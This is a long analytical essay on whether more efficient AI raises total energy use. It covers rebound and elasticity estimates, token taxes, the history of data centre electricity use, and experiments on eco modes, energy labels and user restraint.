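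Their equations also imply that the Jevons effect weakens as AI takes over a market. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, the price elasticity of demand for AI is 1.9 when AI accounts for a tenth of spending and 1.1 when it accounts for nine tenths. Doubling efficiency and halving the price would raise energy use by 87% in the first case and by 7% in the second. This result depends on a fixed budget, and an economy that grew quickly thanks to AI could keep increasing its use of AI.

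### Why it matters what gets more efficient

The table assumes that the price halves along with the energy. That is reasonable when better software lets each chip produce twice as many tokens, because the chip cost per token also halves. It is wrong for improvements that save only electricity, such as better cooling.

Electricity is only about a tenth of the cost, so a company that halved the electricity each token needs but still needed as many chips would cut its costs by about 5%. Even at an elasticity of 1.5, use would rise by only 8%, and total energy would fall to 0.54 of its earlier level. Rebound would cancel about 8% of the saving, compared with 183% in the software case. By this reasoning, a data centre that improves its cooling keeps most of the saving, while a smaller or faster model may increase total energy use.

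A shortage of chips changes the result again. If software doubles the tokens each chip can produce, a busy chip still draws about as much power as before. As long as providers can fill the extra capacity, total electricity use depends on the number of chips and stays about the same whatever the elasticity. The efficiency gain leads to more AI use or lower prices. So until the memory shortage eases, software improvements should do little to lower total electricity use, for the same reason that abstaining does little.

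### What a tax on tokens would do

If cheaper use causes rebound, a tax can keep the price up. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a surcharge on the tokens that AI companies sell, collected where the customer is. They want to replace tax revenue that governments would lose if AI took over people's jobs, and they treat lower use as a drawback, though it would be the goal of a tax meant to reduce electricity use.

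Irwin and colleagues describe a tax set as a percentage of the bill, with 10% as an example. In the case above, with an elasticity of 1.5, a 10% tax introduced at the same time as the efficiency gain would limit the rise in energy use to 23% instead of 41%. To cancel the rebound completely, the tax would have to keep the price at its old level, which means a rate of 100% once costs have halved. Use would then stay the same and energy would fall by half. AI costs have been falling much faster than that. After a tenfold fall, the tax would have to be nine times the untaxed price.

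Buyers' share of a small tax equals the supply elasticity divided by the sum of the supply and demand elasticities. When both elasticities are 1, a 10% tax raises the price to users by about 5% and lowers use by about 5%. When supply is fixed, sellers pay the whole tax and use doesn't change. A token tax in 2027 might therefore mainly reduce the profits of chip and memory makers, although lower profits could discourage them from expanding later.

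Several things would weaken the proposed tax's effect on energy use. It applies only to final consumers, so a chatbot that one company sells to another would be exempt. It is a percentage of the bill, so free use would not be taxed. Irwin and colleagues suggest starting the tax only after AI has brought very large economic growth, so that cheaper AI can spread first. Companies that run open models on their own machines could avoid the tax, and auditors don't yet have a reliable way to count hidden reasoning tokens, which account for much of the energy used in hard tasks.

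The alternative to taxing tokens is taxing calculations. Irwin and colleagues prefer a token tax, partly because a provider that found a way to produce the same text with half the calculations would pay only half the calculation tax. That reduction is an advantage for energy use because it rewards efficiency, and calculations are more closely related to electricity use than tokens are. But the tax on each answer would fall as efficiency rose, so it would do less to prevent rebound. Irwin and colleagues are open to combining the two taxes.

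Wiesner and colleagues suggest a tax based on environmental damage, or a cap on the energy that data centres may use. A cap limits the total whatever the elasticity, as long as governments can measure and enforce it. If data centres were already using everything the cap allowed, someone else could use the electricity that one person saved, so pass-through would be zero. Using less AI would still make the cap easier to meet, which could make it easier for a government to lower it.

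## What past efficiency gains and AI price cuts did to demand

The energy saved by personal restraint and by more efficient AI depends on how much more AI people use when prices fall. Economists have measured this response for driving, laundry and lighting, and since 2025 a few teams have tried to measure it for AI.

### Coal, cars, laundry and light

The English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that better steam engines were making Britain burn more coal. Hull and Sattath (2026) explain in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* that a better engine needs less coal for the same output, but it also makes textiles and transport cheaper, so people buy more of them. In Jevons's Britain, the extra output took more coal than the better engines saved.

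Modern studies of cars and household appliances usually find a much weaker response. *Fuel Efficiency and Motor Vehicle Travel* (2007), by Kenneth Small and Kurt Van Dender, covers American driving between 1966 and 2001. As cars became more efficient, people drove more, which cancelled about 4.5% of the fuel saving in the short run and 22% in the long run. At the incomes and fuel costs of the study's last five years, the long-run loss was only about 11%. Driving takes time as well as fuel, and the price of petrol limits people less as they get richer.

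Demand for laundry is even more limited. About a hundred households in Bern, Kansas, received efficient washing machines in a field trial. Lucas Davis reported in *Durable Goods and Residential Demand for Energy and Water* (2008) that they washed 5.6% more clothes, so nearly all of the saving remained.

The results for cooling were different in Mexico, where the government helped people replace old refrigerators and air conditioners. In *Cash for Coolers* (2014), Davis, Alan Fuchs and Paul Gertler found that a new refrigerator cut a household's electricity use by 8%, about a quarter of what planners had predicted, while a new air conditioner increased it. Refrigerators run all day regardless of the cost of electricity, but many households had been leaving their air conditioners off to save money.

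Lighting is the most extreme case. In *Seven Centuries of Energy Services* (2006), Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson estimated that the price of light in the United Kingdom fell more than 3,000-fold between 1800 and 2000, while use per person rose about 6,500-fold. If the lower price had caused all of that growth, the price elasticity of demand would be about 1.1. But income per person also rose 15-fold, and richer people would have bought more light even if the price had not fallen.

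Typed questions to a chatbot are more like laundry, since someone has to think of each question and read the answer. Agents are closer to lighting or air conditioning. They can work unattended, and many people would probably run more of them if they cost less.

### Estimates for whole economies

These studies measure the direct rebound, meaning extra use of the thing that became more efficient. Money saved on petrol also pays for flights or furniture, which take energy to provide. The economy-wide rebound includes this indirect energy use as well. Santetti (2025), in *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles*, reviews estimates that differ enormously:

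| Where | Method | Economy-wide rebound |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Simulated economy | 30% at first, 50% after about 25 years |
| Austria, households | Simulated economy | 65%, of which 8 to 12% direct |
| Spain | Simulated economy | 87% |
| United States and United Kingdom, 1980–2010 | Statistics on labour, capital and energy | 13% |
| China, 1980–2010 | Statistics on labour, capital and energy | Over 100% |
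| United States and four European countries | Energy use, income and prices over time | 78 to 101% |
| United States, 1995–2009 | Statistics covering 40 countries | 104% |

Estimates of the rebound for the United States alone run from 13% to 104%. Simulations depend heavily on the elasticities that researchers put into them, as Santetti points out. Santetti's own estimate for the United States is close to 100%, with any saving gone within about three years. It comes from a statistical model that treats an unexpected change in energy use as a change in efficiency if economic activity and energy prices don't explain it. That definition is broad enough to include the effect of a mild winter, which lowers energy use for a while without any change in prices or output. The return to normal would then look like a complete rebound.

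The relevant rebound for AI's own electricity use is the direct one. If cheaper AI helps a company drill more oil, the extra energy counts towards the oil industry's total, not that of data centres. The Austrian result suggests that most of an economy-wide rebound can be indirect, so a figure near 100% for a whole economy doesn't imply one near 100% for AI.

### The plateau of the 2010s

Data centres look at first like an exception to Jevons's rule. In *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020), published in *Science*, Eric Masanet of Northwestern University and colleagues estimated that the amount of computing in data centres worldwide grew by 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by about 6%, to roughly 205 TWh. In Northwestern University's *Data Centers Use Less Energy Than You Think* (2020), the researchers attributed this to large efficiency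 gains.

The two percentages imply that the energy needed for a given amount of computing fell by about 84%, or roughly 20% a year. If the amount of computing had stayed the same, electricity use would also have fallen by 84%. It rose slightly instead, which could be described as a rebound of about 107%. Alternatively, people may have been going to adopt smartphones, streaming and social media anyway, in which case efficiency prevented a more than sixfold rise in electricity use. Both descriptions fit the data, and choosing between them requires knowing how much computing people would have used if it had stayed expensive, which nobody observed.

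Wiesner and colleagues cite the same figures as evidence that demand for earlier digital services levelled off, which let efficiency gains catch up. That is plausible, but the plateau alone can't prove it, because total computing was still growing by about a quarter each year.

The plateau ended in the United States before chatbots became popular. Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that the country's data centres used 58 TWh of electricity in 2014 and 176 TWh in 2023, when they accounted for 4.4% of American electricity use (Berkeley Lab, 2025). Their use more than doubled between 2017 and 2023, largely because companies installed more AI servers. ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022, so most of that growth can't have come from people chatting with it.

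Some of the earlier savings were also hard to repeat. Wiesner and colleagues note that PUE at the largest operators has levelled off at around 1.1, so eliminating the remaining overhead would save only another 9%.

### Forecasts that went wrong

Peter Huber and Mark Mills predicted in *Dig More Coal, the PCs Are Coming*, a 1999 *Forbes* article, that computers and the internet could need half of America's electricity within about a decade. Nothing close to that happened. In *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology* (2015), Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler projected that data centres would use about 3,000 TWh worldwide in 2030 in their central case and about 1,100 TWh in their best case. The IEA now expects about 950 TWh, which is below even the best case.

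Masanet and colleagues criticised "oft-cited yet simplistic" analyses that extended the growth in demand and overlooked the growth in efficiency. Extending the flat trend in data centres' electricity use from 2010 to 2018 would have been just as misleading. It would have predicted a little over 200 TWh in 2025, and the IEA's figure for that year is 485 TWh. The two estimates may not cover exactly the same data centres, but that can't explain a gap this large. Berkeley Lab's projection for American data centres in 2028 runs from 325 to 580 TWh, and a range that wide seems right given how poorly past trends have predicted demand.

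### What AI buyers do when prices differ

Token prices allow a more direct test. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of AI models from many sellers, and it publishes how many tokens each model processes. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, estimate that it handles about 2% of the world's tokens and probably over-represents developers and other sophisticated users. OpenRouter's data don't directly describe people who use a free chatbot or pay a flat subscription, because they face no price per token.

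Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used OpenRouter's data to estimate the price elasticity of demand. In their main estimate, a 1% lower price was associated with about 1.1% more tokens sold. They compared companies selling access to the same open model at different prices, because more expensive models are often better and attract customers for that reason. The estimate holds constant the model, the day and each seller's usual popularity, and adjusts for speed, waiting time and the longest text the seller accepts.

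Demirer and colleagues conclude that there is limited scope for the Jevons paradox. That seems odd at first, because their estimated elasticity of 1.1 is slightly above 1, the level at which extra use cancels the whole saving. The statistical margin is also wide, from about 0.7 to 1.5.

They reach this conclusion because the estimate includes customers switching between sellers. If ten companies sell the same model and one cuts its price by 10%, it may sell 11% more tokens only because customers leave the other nine, with no change in total use. The elasticity of total demand must therefore be smaller than the estimate, and Demirer and colleagues think it is substantially smaller, though they don't estimate it. OpenRouter's software can also choose a seller automatically, taking price into account, so some of the measured response comes from the software and not from customers.

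The data also show only what happens within days, while a company may need a year to decide that cheaper AI is worth building into its products. Demirer and colleagues leave open whether the Jevons paradox appears over longer periods, and they consider the enormous growth in token use consistent with a strong long-run response. Three of the four authors also worked for Amazon or Microsoft, which sell AI computing. Executives in that industry often cite the paradox to promise growth, so a finding against it does little to serve their employers' interests.

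### The study of 100 trillion tokens

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenRouter's internal records, covering more than 100 trillion tokens. OpenRouter produced the study with a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. Comparing models by price and total use, it finds that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. The study concludes that demand is inelastic overall, but also reports "some evidence" of the Jevons paradox, because some models that became very cheap were used in far more products and processed more tokens in total.

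Neither conclusion is secure. The flat line comes from comparing different models, which Demirer and colleagues tried to avoid. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 13 times as much per token as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and still processed about one and a half times as many tokens. Alibaba's small Qwen 2 7B cost about a third as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash and processed several thousand times fewer tokens. Customers evidently care a great deal about quality, and when good models are also expensive, the line could be flat even if price strongly affects demand.

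The evidence for the paradox, by contrast, may overstate how much price cuts raise demand. Popular cheap models may have taken work from other models, and they would have gained users anyway as developers learned what AI could do. Aubakirova and colleagues say they don't try to analyse the paradox formally or establish causes. Their study is a good record of what people bought on one marketplace, but it gives little indication of how much more they would buy at a lower price.

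### Newer estimates, and a price cut that should have helped

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked OpenRouter's models weekly from February 2024 and scored each version's ability using benchmarks. They estimate an elasticity of about 0.7 for versions of equal ability. This figure also includes switching, but between models rather than sellers. When they included only versions whose own price changed, the estimate fell to 0.36 and was too uncertain to rule out zero.

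In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models at about a tenth of its competitors' prices. If the competitors had suddenly cut their own prices in response, researchers would have had a better experiment for measuring how customers react. But the competitors barely changed their prices. Zhang and colleagues applied the same method to all 26 eight-week periods in their data, and the result for the DeepSeek weeks was ordinary. AI companies rarely change the price of an existing model (it happened in 3.5% of cases in a typical week). Instead, they release a better model at a similar price and let customers switch.

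Demirer and colleagues compared use in the 20 days before and after several model launches. Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced its predecessor's tokens almost one for one, while the cheap and fast Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to add new use without displacing other models. Across the whole marketplace, only one major release, xAI's inexpensive coding model Grok Code Fast 1, coincided with an unusual jump in total tokens. The launches that seemed to add use were of cheap models, which suggests that low prices may increase demand. But a few launches are weak evidence, because one large new customer arriving in the same week would produce the same pattern.

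Hull and Sattath collected estimates of the price elasticity of demand for cloud computing, where customers rent ordinary virtual machines. They were studying a proposal by some cryptographers that Bitcoin-style mining should perform useful calculations instead of wasted ones. They showed that this could increase electricity use, because the mining reward would subsidize computing. In their example, with an elasticity of 3, total use rises by 20% even though the wasteful mining has stopped. Whether such a rise would happen depends on the elasticity for AI calculations, which nobody has measured, so they used cloud computing as the closest substitute.

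| What the researchers compared | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| Sellers of the same open AI model (Demirer and colleagues) | 1.1 |
| Different AI models, ignoring quality (Aubakirova and colleagues) | 0.05 to 0.07 |
| AI models of equal ability (Zhang and colleagues) | about 0.7 |
| The same AI model before and after a price change (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.36, uncertain |
| Cloud computing in 2013 (cited by Hull and Sattath) | 1.2 |
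| Cloud computing, newer studies (cited by Hull and Sattath) | 0.5 to 0.94 |

If we set aside the comparison that ignores quality, the short-run elasticity of total demand for AI tokens seems to be somewhat below 1. The long-run elasticity could be higher, if the cloud market is a guide. Cloud demand had an elasticity above 1 when the industry was young and new customers were still discovering uses for it, and AI in 2026 is at a similar stage. However, the cloud studies used different data and methods, which may explain the apparent decline in elasticity since then.

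Judging by these numbers, other users would probably take up a good part of the capacity that someone frees by cutting back. If supply had an elasticity of 1, a demand elasticity of 0.5 would give a pass-through of 0.67, and 1.1 would give 0.48. Until the memory shortage ends, fixed supply matters far more than the demand elasticity.

Elasticity also matters for someone who keeps using AI but chooses lighter models. Suppose a developer who pays by the token moves work to a model that uses a sixth of the energy at a sixth of the price. If the developer ran the same number of tasks, energy use would fall by 83%. At an elasticity of 0.5, the developer would run about 2.4 times as many tasks, and energy use would fall by 59%. A person who is trying to save electricity can avoid this increase by not running extra tasks, but that is harder for a company where hundreds of employees see only that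 the tool has become cheaper.

### How fast savings and use have grown

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), by Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Google's 33-fold cut in the energy of its median prompt was steeper still. In the 2010s, efficiency gains of about 20% a year kept data centres' electricity use flat. Despite the much faster recent gains, electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025.

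The most obvious explanation is that lower prices caused the growth, and *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a literature survey, calls falling prices and rising use "consistent with a Jevons-like rebound". It describes a sensible mechanism in which an agent that reads millions of tokens for one task isn't worth running at high prices but becomes worthwhile below some price, adding new demand. Borri and colleagues found that requests in which a model uses outside tools, a common sign of an agent at work, grew from almost none of OpenRouter's tokens in 2024 to about half by April 2026. Their share of spending rose more slowly because the price of these tokens was falling.

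But agents also spread because models became good enough to finish the work. An agent that fails at most tasks isn't worth running even if it's free. Saying that the growth is consistent with a price effect is therefore a weak claim, because prices fell throughout the period and growth from almost any cause would have coincided with falling prices.

Crediting all of OpenRouter's growth to lower prices can be misleading. Its weekly volume rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, while the price of a given level of ability fell by 71% a year, according to Zhang and colleagues. If lower prices had caused all of the growth, the price elasticity would be almost 3, several times higher than any direct estimate for AI. The marketplace also gained customers as it became better known, although Zhang and colleagues found that its token volume grew no faster than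 the volume Google reports for its own products. Most of the growth probably came from better models and new users, or from slow adoption that daily and weekly price data miss.

### How much would AI use have grown anyway?

The size of the rebound in 2025 depends on how much AI use would have grown without efficiency gains. As a rough example, suppose that efficiency improved 13-fold, that energy per unit of use and prices fell in step, and that AI use would have tripled anyway. Without the efficiency gain, electricity use would also have tripled. With the gain but no extra use in response, it would have fallen to 0.23 times its starting level. It actually rose to 1.5 times that level, so under these assumptions the rebound cancelled 46% of the expected saving.

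| Growth in AI use without any efficiency gain | Implied elasticity | Rebound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.16 | 154% |
| 1.5 times | 1 | 100% |
| 3 times | 0.73 | 46% |
| 5 times | 0.53 | 24% |
| 10 times | 0.26 | 8% |

On these assumptions, the Jevons paradox held in 2025 only if AI use would otherwise have grown by less than 50%, however fast efficiency improved. That looks too low, since the main providers' active users tripled in a year and many people moved to longer tasks. The middle rows look more realistic. They also match the direct elasticity estimates, but the inputs are too rough for that agreement to count for much.

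Two complications point to a larger rebound. Some of those new users came because AI was cheap, since companies can give a service away to a billion people only when each answer costs very little. Part of the tripling is therefore rebound. The table also leaves out the limited supply of chips. AI-focused data centres used roughly 100 TWh in 2024, and tripling that within a year would have required enough new computing to use another 200 TWh, far more than the industry could have built. If the industry could build only about as much as it did, electricity use would have risen by about 50% with or without the efficiency gains, which is a rebound of 100% by the table's method.

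Customers also spend some of the savings on better models. Firms are upgrading to more capable models as prices fall, according to a passage that asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger* quotes from Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis's version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. The ability score of the median token sold on OpenRouter rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. Zhang and colleagues found that the average price customers paid per token fell by only 17% a year, while the price of a given level of ability fell by 71% a year.

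A 13-fold fall in the cost of last year's AI ability saves much less energy when customers keep moving to this year's models. Similarly, personal computers became far more powerful while their prices fell only modestly. A person who is content with last year's quality can get it for a small fraction of the energy, if a provider still offers it. Many business customers already choose less capable models. At the end of 2025, nine in ten tokens on OpenRouter went to models clearly below the best available, mostly because cheaper ones were good enough for jobs like translation.

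### The argument over efficiency as a solution

Sasha Luccioni, Emma Strubell and Kate Crawford argue in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025) that better technology alone won't reduce AI's environmental harm. They think the debate focuses on direct effects, such as data centres' energy and water use, and neglects what people and companies do with cheaper AI. Whether efficiency lowers total harm depends on business incentives, government policy and social habits as well as engineering. They want researchers to combine measurements of AI systems with economic and social studies of how people use them.

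Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) take up this argument in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for Germany's informatics society. They point out that Google's emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite efficiency gains and purchases of renewable power, and that Microsoft's had grown by 29% since 2020. These figures show that efficiency didn't keep up with growth, but not that it caused the growth. Google would presumably have emitted more in 2024 if it had still been using 2019 chips.

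Optimists can point to the 2010s, when computing grew more than sixfold and electricity use hardly changed, despite repeated warnings that it would rise sharply. Direct estimates of elasticity are also mostly below 1, and rebound effects for cars and washing machines were modest. On this view, demand for AI will level off once people have found the uses they care about, and efficiency gains will then catch up, as they did with search and video.

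The optimists have the stronger argument about chatbots, where people's time and attention limit use. Their case is weaker for AI as a whole, because agents and reasoning models can use far more computing without anyone spending more time on them. The history of data centres also supports them less than it seems to, because efficiency is improving much faster now than in the 2010s and electricity use is still rising quickly. Waiting for even faster gains is therefore a poor way to limit that growth.

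The evidence therefore supports Luccioni and colleagues' claim that efficiency alone doesn't guarantee lower total energy use. The stronger claim that making AI more efficient increases its electricity use is still unproven. Testing it would require a large, sudden price change that affected only some customers, and records of everything the customers bought before the change and for at least a year after it. AI companies could run such an experiment on their own users, and some may already have done so, but none has published one.

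## Experiments and surveys on whether users cut back

Falling prices and better models increase AI use. Concern about the environment could reduce it, but only if people act on that concern. Opinion polls cover thousands of people but record only self-reported behavior. Experiments are much smaller, and only some record what people actually do.

### How many people say they hold back

*Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about that impact, up from 41% in 2025. But Americans are also using AI more. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of adults use chatbots, substantially more than in summer 2024, and about one in four use them daily.

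Far fewer people say they have acted on the concern. In an American survey of 3,597 workers and students, 19% of the workers and 36% of the students said they had at some point avoided AI for environmental reasons. Only 232 of the respondents were students, and "at some point" could mean skipping a single image. In the United Kingdom, 42% of adults deliberately limit their AI use, according to a June survey of 2,055 people reported in King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026). Their most common reason was privacy and security (29%), followed by a preference for working the way they already do (22%), so at most 22% gave the environment as a reason.

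People who limit their AI use may still use it a lot. In the British survey, Generation Z adults were more likely than millennials or baby boomers to use AI regularly, and also more likely to limit it. Many people may be unable to cut back much, since 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to.

Growth in the number of users can quickly hide the effect of people leaving. ChatGPT had just over 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion in September 2026, a gain of roughly 35 million a month. If 5% of users quit, new ones would replace them in under two months at that rate. Avoidance could still make the total lower than it would have been, but user numbers alone aren't enough to estimate by how much.

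Researchers don't yet know whether people who care more about the environment use AI less. *Towards Sustainable AI* (2026), a research plan, notes that nobody has quantified how AI's environmental impact affects decisions to use it. A survey described in *LOCO 2026 Lightning Talk Abstracts* (2026) will test for a link between environmental concern and AI use, and whether it is weaker when people need AI to save time than when they use it for fun.

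### What people intend after reading about AI's energy use

The largest experiment measured only intentions. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned a nationally representative sample of 2,142 Americans to read a short text about AI's environmental harms, one about its benefits, or nothing. People who read about the harms, including a comparison of AI's energy use with that of whole nations, scored 9.3 points lower than the control group on intended future use of AI.

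The text had no clear effect on willingness to buy a premium subscription. Only 397 participants already paid for one, too few to determine whether the text made people more likely to cancel. This matters because a cancelled subscription could affect electricity use far more than a light user's queries do. People are also likely to cut back less in the following weeks than they say they will just after reading a warning.

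Small obstacles may do more than messages to change how people intend to use AI. Oregon State University's *Design tweaks promote responsible AI use, environmental protection, research shows* describes how the university's researchers tested both on people asking AI for an image. Making users first search for existing images and specify details of the one they wanted strengthened their intention to use AI responsibly. Messages about AI's environmental effects raised trust in the system but mostly didn't change intentions.

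### Labels and model choice

An energy label can strongly affect which of two models people choose. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me*, offered 365 British adults two invented models, one with five stars for performance and the other with three. Some participants also saw an energy grade like those on European appliances, F for the stronger model and B for the weaker one. The share choosing the weaker model was 4.7% without the grades and 39.3% with them. Both choices led to the same model, GPT-4o mini.

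The 4.7% baseline is probably too low. Without the grades, participants had no reason to pick the three-star model. Real small models are often faster and cheaper, and business customers already use them heavily for that reason. That would leave fewer people to switch because of a label. The participants also earned £1 for about ten minutes of work and had little to lose from a poor answer.

People who chose the efficient model rated it as less satisfying and lower in quality, although the two models were identical. That could lead some of them to return to the larger model. Klesel and Messer also tested whether a green choice made people feel free to use AI more, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. The two groups sent similar numbers of prompts of similar length, but the tests had only a 5 to 12% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed.

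In *The Generative Energy Arena (GEA)* (Arriaga, Martínez and colleagues, 2025), visitors to the study's website, mostly students on an online course, put a question to two unnamed models of different sizes and chose the answer they preferred. Those who chose the larger model's answer then learned that the other model had used less energy, and could change their vote. Over 694 questions, about 46% of these votes switched.

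The smaller models then won more than 75% of comparisons, but this figure is inflated because the formula counts every tie as a win for the smaller model. The team never asked people who had picked the smaller model to reconsider. The more useful result is that large and small models won almost equally often before anyone saw the energy information. For slogans, recipes and simple explanations, most of these users would have lost little by using the smaller model all along.

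A subtler cue had a smaller effect. In *Evaluating Visual Nudges and User Trade-Offs for Sustainable Computing in AI Interfaces*, Starke, Dauth and colleagues showed 93 people mock-ups of a chatbot and had them choose between options that differed in speed, quality and environmental impact. Some participants also saw a living, drooping or dead plant beside each option. The plants raised the share of choices that went to low-impact options from 17.8% to 23.8%, mainly because more people accepted a lower-quality answer. The choices were hypothetical, so participants never had to wait for an answer or use a lower-quality one.

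### When the wait and the work were real

People were much less patient when the delay was real. In *When LLMs Slow Down*, Kim, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave 89 American computer science students a working chatbot with five "eco modes" that lowered estimated emissions by answering more slowly. The mildest mode wrote at roughly half speed, and the students preferred it to the normal mode in about 45% of cases. They preferred the slowest mode, which wrote at a tenth of normal speed, in under 5%. Environmentally minded students were more willing to use the mildest mode, but this difference shrank as delays grew. Nearly two thirds of the students said they were unlikely to use such a system regularly.

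Kim and colleagues estimate that the mildest mode saves 12 grams of carbon dioxide per query. That is over 100 times the emissions of a median Gemini prompt, even when Gemini's emissions are calculated from the average power on the grids Google uses. The saving is probably so large mainly because their normal mode handles one query at a time on four chips, while the eco modes process queries together. Large commercial services already process queries together, so most of this saving wouldn't be available to a ChatGPT user.

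Patkar, Rani and colleagues (2026), in *From Perception to Action*, recorded how 11 people used a chatbot over five days of ordinary work. The chatbot offered efficient, balanced and high-performance modes, and displayed estimated energy use before and after each prompt. Participants sent 55.8% of their 278 prompts in the efficient mode. Patkar and colleagues estimate that all the prompts together used 47% less energy than they would have in the high-performance mode.

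The 47% saving is an upper estimate, because there was no control group and some participants would surely have used a lighter model anyway. The saving was 145 Wh, or 2.6 Wh per person per day. Over a year that would be about 1 kWh each, roughly the electricity an average American household uses in an hour.

The savings also came from a small share of the energy use, because people switched to the efficient mode for easy questions and kept the high-performance mode for work they cared about. The high-performance mode handled under a quarter of the prompts but used about 89% of the energy, and three heavy users accounted for 77%. In a separate survey of 77 people by the same team, 69% wanted an energy-efficient mode, but only 39% would choose one that performed worse.

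Only one of these studies counted people's use of ChatGPT itself. In *GPTFootprint*, Graves, Larrieu and colleagues (2025) gave nine students a browser extension that showed the energy and water their queries used, gave them a score out of 100, and suggested a break after every seven queries. The students said they learned a lot, and several felt guilty, but their total queries rose by 18.6% during the week. Four students used ChatGPT less, four used it more and one didn't change. The student with the largest increase had writing to do, and another was applying for jobs.

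A one-week study of nine people is too small and short to show that the extension increased use, but it does show how easily a deadline can outweigh a warning. This happened even though the extension assumed 2.9 Wh per query, about ten times recent estimates for an ordinary chat.

### The nearest large-scale evidence

No company or university seems to have published a large randomised trial of showing energy information to ordinary users of a commercial chatbot. The closest equivalent is in household electricity, where some utilities send customers reports comparing their consumption with their neighbours'. Klesel and Messer cite a typical saving of 2% from these reports. Brodeur and colleagues summarise a review of more than 430 studies in which campaigns raised environmentally friendly behaviour by 2 to 12 percentage points. Financial incentives and comparisons with other people worked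 best. Education and feedback, the methods most similar to an energy display in a chatbot, worked least well.

Households have a stronger incentive to save energy than chatbot users, because they pay for each kilowatt-hour. But switching models is easier than heating a home less, so the response to AI labels could be larger. The two results give a rough range for the possible savings. The IEA's generous estimate is that all the world's chatbot questions use 3.65 TWh a year, and a 2% cut would save 0.07 TWh. If labels instead moved 35% of queries to models that used 80% less energy, an optimistic reading of Klesel and Messer's result, the saving would be about 1 TWh.

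Data centres' electricity use grew by 69 TWh in 2025, so the lower figure equals about nine hours of that growth and the higher one about five days. Both figures hold only if nobody else uses the capacity these users free up.

### Which advice saves the most energy

Some of the advice given to people who want to cut back is good, and some is nearly useless. In ABC News' *AI is an energy and water hog* (2026), experts suggest avoiding AI for calculations, directions, shop opening hours and recipes, keeping prompts short, and leaving out polite phrases. By the article's figures, a complex video uses about a thousand times as much energy as a text answer, so the choice of task matters far more than the wording of a prompt.

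The table ranks common advice by the energy it would save each time someone follows it, using figures from calculations and laboratory tests. The savings for short chats are based on Patkar and colleagues' formula, in which GPT-4o uses 0.00021 Wh for each token it reads and 0.00083 Wh for each token it writes.

| Advice | Approximate saving each time (Wh) |
|---|---|
| Don't generate a short video | 7 to 320 |
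| Don't give an agent a task that needs reasoning | 50 |
| Give that task to a model that uses a sixth of the energy | 40 |
| Turn off reasoning | 1, or about 7 with a very large model |
| Paste one page instead of a 10,000-token document | 2 |
| Don't generate an image | 0.2 to 1.6 |
| Don't ask an ordinary question | 0.3 |
| Ask the question of a very small model | 0.25 |
| Ask for an answer half as long | 0.1 |
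| Don't send a separate "thank you" | 0.05 |
| Cut ten words from a prompt | 0.003 |

The figures for video, images, agents and reasoning cover only the energy used by the chips, so the full savings would be larger. Sending a "thank you" uses energy beyond what it takes to process those two words, because the model also generates a reply and, in a long conversation, may have to process the earlier messages again.

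Someone who asked an AI five fewer questions a day, such as requests for recipes, would save about 0.5 kWh a year, less than the energy used to generate two of the most energy-intensive video clips. Turning off reasoning saves more, though how much depends on the model and the question. In a German test of 14 open models, reasoning models produced up to 50 times the emissions of models that answered concisely, according to BBC Science Focus' *These are the worst ChatGPT prompts for the environment, study claims*.

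A shorter answer saves far more energy than a shorter prompt, although experts who recommend conciseness usually mean the prompt. Solovyeva and Castor (2026), in *Towards Green AI*, measured ten small models on programming tasks and found that writing the answer used most of the energy. Three models kept writing after they had finished the task, and stopping them saved 44 to 89% of the energy without making the code less accurate. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and large commercial ones may write less unnecessary text, but users can do something similar by asking for only the code or pressing the stop button.

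Patkar and colleagues worry that people who get a weak answer from a small model will ask again or switch to a larger one, which could use more energy overall. If the small model uses a sixth as much energy as the large one, and people switch only when it fails, trying it first saves energy on average as long as it succeeds more than one time in six. Small models easily exceed that rate on most everyday tasks, although a failed attempt by an agent can also waste an hour of someone's time.

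The advice people will accept isn't always the advice that saves energy. Starke and colleagues' participants chose slow options in 33% of cases and low-quality ones in only 12%, but the students who faced real delays soon lost patience. The efficient mode in the five-day study was popular because it took one click and didn't slow anyone down. There was no sign in the 11 participants' logs that any of them had learned to write shorter prompts.

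### Defaults set by providers and employers

A default affects everyone who doesn't change it, including people who have never thought about AI's energy use. In a winter office experiment, researchers lowered the default thermostat setting by 1°C. Employees could turn the heating back up, but many evidently didn't do so fully, and the average chosen setting fell by 0.38°C.

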